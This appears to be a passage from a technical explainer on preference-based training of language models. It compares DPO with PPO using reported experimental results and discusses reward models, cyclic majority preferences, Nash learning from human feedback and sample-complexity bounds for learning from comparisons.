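Xu and colleagues also argue that DPO is more likely than PPO to favour answers that nobody has compared. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B with probability 0.5 each and never gives C, and A beats B in the only comparison. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once B's probability is zero, so a policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimises the loss. PPO can't arrive at this policy, because the KL-penalised solution never gives an answer that the starting model can't give.

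This example depends on C starting at exactly zero. A language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability. In that case, a reward model could also fit the comparison while giving C an enormous reward, and PPO would then make C more likely. In practice, PPO samples its own answers and applies the KL penalty to them, while DPO's loss covers only recorded answers. In a small test with eight prompts and eight possible answers, both DPO and the reward model overrated some answers that were missing from the comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's penalty kept such answers unlikely.

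For a more realistic test, Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on comparisons that put safety before helpfulness. Separate evaluation models then scored the answers:

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after imitating safe answers from the dataset | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO, four rounds of new answers labelled by a reward model | 99.9% | −2.96 |

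The starting model had learned from different data, so the recorded comparisons mostly covered answers unlike its own. First training it to imitate the dataset's safe answers reduced this mismatch and helped DPO. Generating new answers and labelling them with a reward model closed the gap with PPO in safety, but not in helpfulness. These are the two steps DPO was meant to leave out, though this version still avoids PPO's value network and clipped update.

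The difference was smaller on general dialogue. GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better 42% of the time and DPO's better 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. Against the version of DPO with new answers, PPO led 36% to 28%.

PPO's strongest result came from competitive programming. On the CodeContests test set, the starting model solved 15.2% of the problems with up to ten submissions for each, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. DPO on recorded correct and incorrect programs reduced it to zero, and the model often wrote meaningless code. Even with newly generated programs, DPO reached only 3.2%. But PPO learned from a program that ran test cases, not from human comparisons, so the experiment shows how much new attempts help when they can be checked almost perfectly. PPO also needed a capable starting model. On another set of programming problems, it improved the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models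 but made the 7-billion-parameter one slightly worse.

### Why a reward model might help

It is odd that training a reward model first works better than training the policy directly on the comparisons. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and generating more answers doesn't add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both methods reach the same policy under idealised conditions, mainly that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and that training finds the exact optimum.

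Swamy and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment on Reddit summaries. They trained one model with DPO on the recorded comparisons. For the second, they fitted a reward model to those comparisons, used it to score 25 new summaries per prompt, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Both models had the same starting point, loss, settings and number of updates. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second model's summaries did better. Applying the second procedure to a policy that had already finished direct training improved it further, without any new human judgements.

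Neither model in this experiment used PPO, so the gain must have come from the reward model and the fresh answers. Most comparisons don't separate their effect from PPO's.

New answers alone don't seem to explain it either. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly improved the results. Swamy and colleagues also tried starting with comparisons between the initial model's summaries, so that the recorded data matched the policy. One round of sampling from the initial model then did no better than direct training. But sampling from the directly trained policy still improved the results, so a mismatch between the data and the policy doesn't fully explain the improvement.

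The reward model also predicted held-out comparisons more accurately than the rewards implied by a policy, although the model and the policy had trained on the same data from the same starting point. It was better at picking good summaries from a large sample, too.

Their explanation is that a good answer is often easier to recognise than to write. In a maze, a reward only has to check that a path reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while a policy has to give the right turn in every square. A few comparisons may be enough to learn the reward but not the policy. Reinforcement learning can then use the reward to find a policy, which requires computation but no more human comparisons.

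Swamy and colleagues suggest that a reward model helps because recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as larger reward models did, so judging a summary seems to be relatively simple. They present the explanation as a hypothesis that their tests did not refute. If it is right, a reward model should help less where writing a good answer is no harder than recognising one.

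Collecting new comparisons can help, as can generating new answers. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) use recorded comparisons to estimate which rewards and environments are plausible. Their algorithm then draws two plausible pairs of reward and environment, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies, and asks a person which trajectory is better. They report that this beats DPO and a related direct method in two benchmark environments. The theory assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a Bradley–Terry judge whose reliability the learner can take into account. Because the algorithm still estimates the reward, the results support collecting new comparisons more than they support leaving out the reward model.

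### When majorities go round in circles

DPO has no separate reward model, but it still assumes that each answer has a score. Suppose three people rank three answers:

- one prefers A to B to C;
- one prefers B to C to A;
- one prefers C to A to B.

Each person's preferences are consistent, but two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No score can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

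If the data contains equally many comparisons of each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every pair. The error is larger if nobody has compared A with C. The fitted gaps between A and B and between B and C are then both log 2, so the model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. More comparisons of the same two pairs would only make the wrong prediction more certain. Swamy and colleagues accept that the Bradley–Terry assumption is unreasonable for data pooled from many people, though most of their analysis uses it.

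Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the score with a model that takes two answers and predicts the probability P(y beats y′ | x). It treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to give the answer that people prefer. The goal is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time, which is called a von Neumann winner in the theory of learning from comparisons.

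In the example, the winner gives each answer a third of the time. Against a rival that always answers A, it ties when it answers A, wins a third of the time when it answers B, and wins two thirds of the time when it answers C. That averages to 50%, and by symmetry the same is true against B and C. Any fixed answer would lose two thirds of the time to one of the others.

A policy gradient can train towards this goal. Draw an answer y from the policy and a rival answer y′, then update by

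Δθ = α ( P(y beats y′ | x) − ½ ) ∇log π(y | x; θ)

with a KL penalty as before. This is REINFORCE with the probability of winning as the reward and ½ as the baseline.

The choice of rival answers can affect whether training converges. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. If the policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, and the rival answers come from the same policy, A wins 50% of its comparisons on average, B wins 43% and C wins 57%. The update therefore moves the policy towards C. Once C is common, B wins most often, and once B is common, A does, so the policy can keep cycling among the three. Munos and colleagues draw the rival from a mixture of the current policy and the starting policy, and prove that an idealised version of the algorithm converges with the KL penalty.

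Self-play preference optimisation, a 2024 method by Swamy and collaborators, compares several answers from the current policy with each other and uses each answer's share of wins as its reward. This fits easily into a group-based method such as GRPO. If four answers win three, two, one and none of their comparisons, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 judgements per prompt, so in practice a model has to do most of the judging.

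These methods do not need a consistent score, but a model that predicts comparisons can still be wrong about unfamiliar text. A 50% guarantee also does not identify who is dissatisfied. In the three-person example, every answer is somebody's last choice, and the winning policy gives each person their last choice a third of the time.

### Whether comparisons cost more data than numbers

A comparison seems to contain much less information than a numerical reward, but in theory, the number of trajectories needed can grow at the same rate for both. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that sees one number at the end of each trajectory. To get within ε of the best expected return, their algorithm needs a number of trajectories of order

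C d H³ / ε²

ignoring logarithmic factors. H is the trajectory's length, d measures how complicated the possible reward and value functions are, and C measures how hard it is for one set of experience to cover everything that different policies might do. Doubling the length multiplies the requirement by eight, and halving the allowed error multiplies it by four. Chen and colleagues extend the algorithm to comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model and prove equivalent efficiency.

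This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the numerical reward in this setting can be random and may be just 0 or 1. The result concerns how fast the amount of data needed grows, so learning from comparisons could still take several times as much data in practice. If people's preferences are circular, the Bradley–Terry assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

Giving feedback only at the end of a trajectory can increase the data a learner needs far more than replacing numbers with comparisons does. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem with known dynamics in which a learner that sees a reward after each step needs on the order of d²/ε² trajectories, while one that sees only the total reward needs a number exponential in d. Comparing two whole trajectories also gives no feedback on individual steps, so it presumably has the same difficulty. This is a worst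 case, and many tasks have enough structure to avoid it.

Chen and colleagues also show that fitting a reward model first and then using it to plan exploration can fail completely. An early mistake in the reward may keep the learner from trying the trajectories that would correct it, however much data it collects. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward and value functions together, favouring combinations that fit the data and predict a high return. In general, this optimisation takes too much computation for large networks. When each action has only one possible result, as when a language model adds a token to its text, they can use a simpler algorithm that recovers the total reward from differences between values, much as inverse preference learning does.
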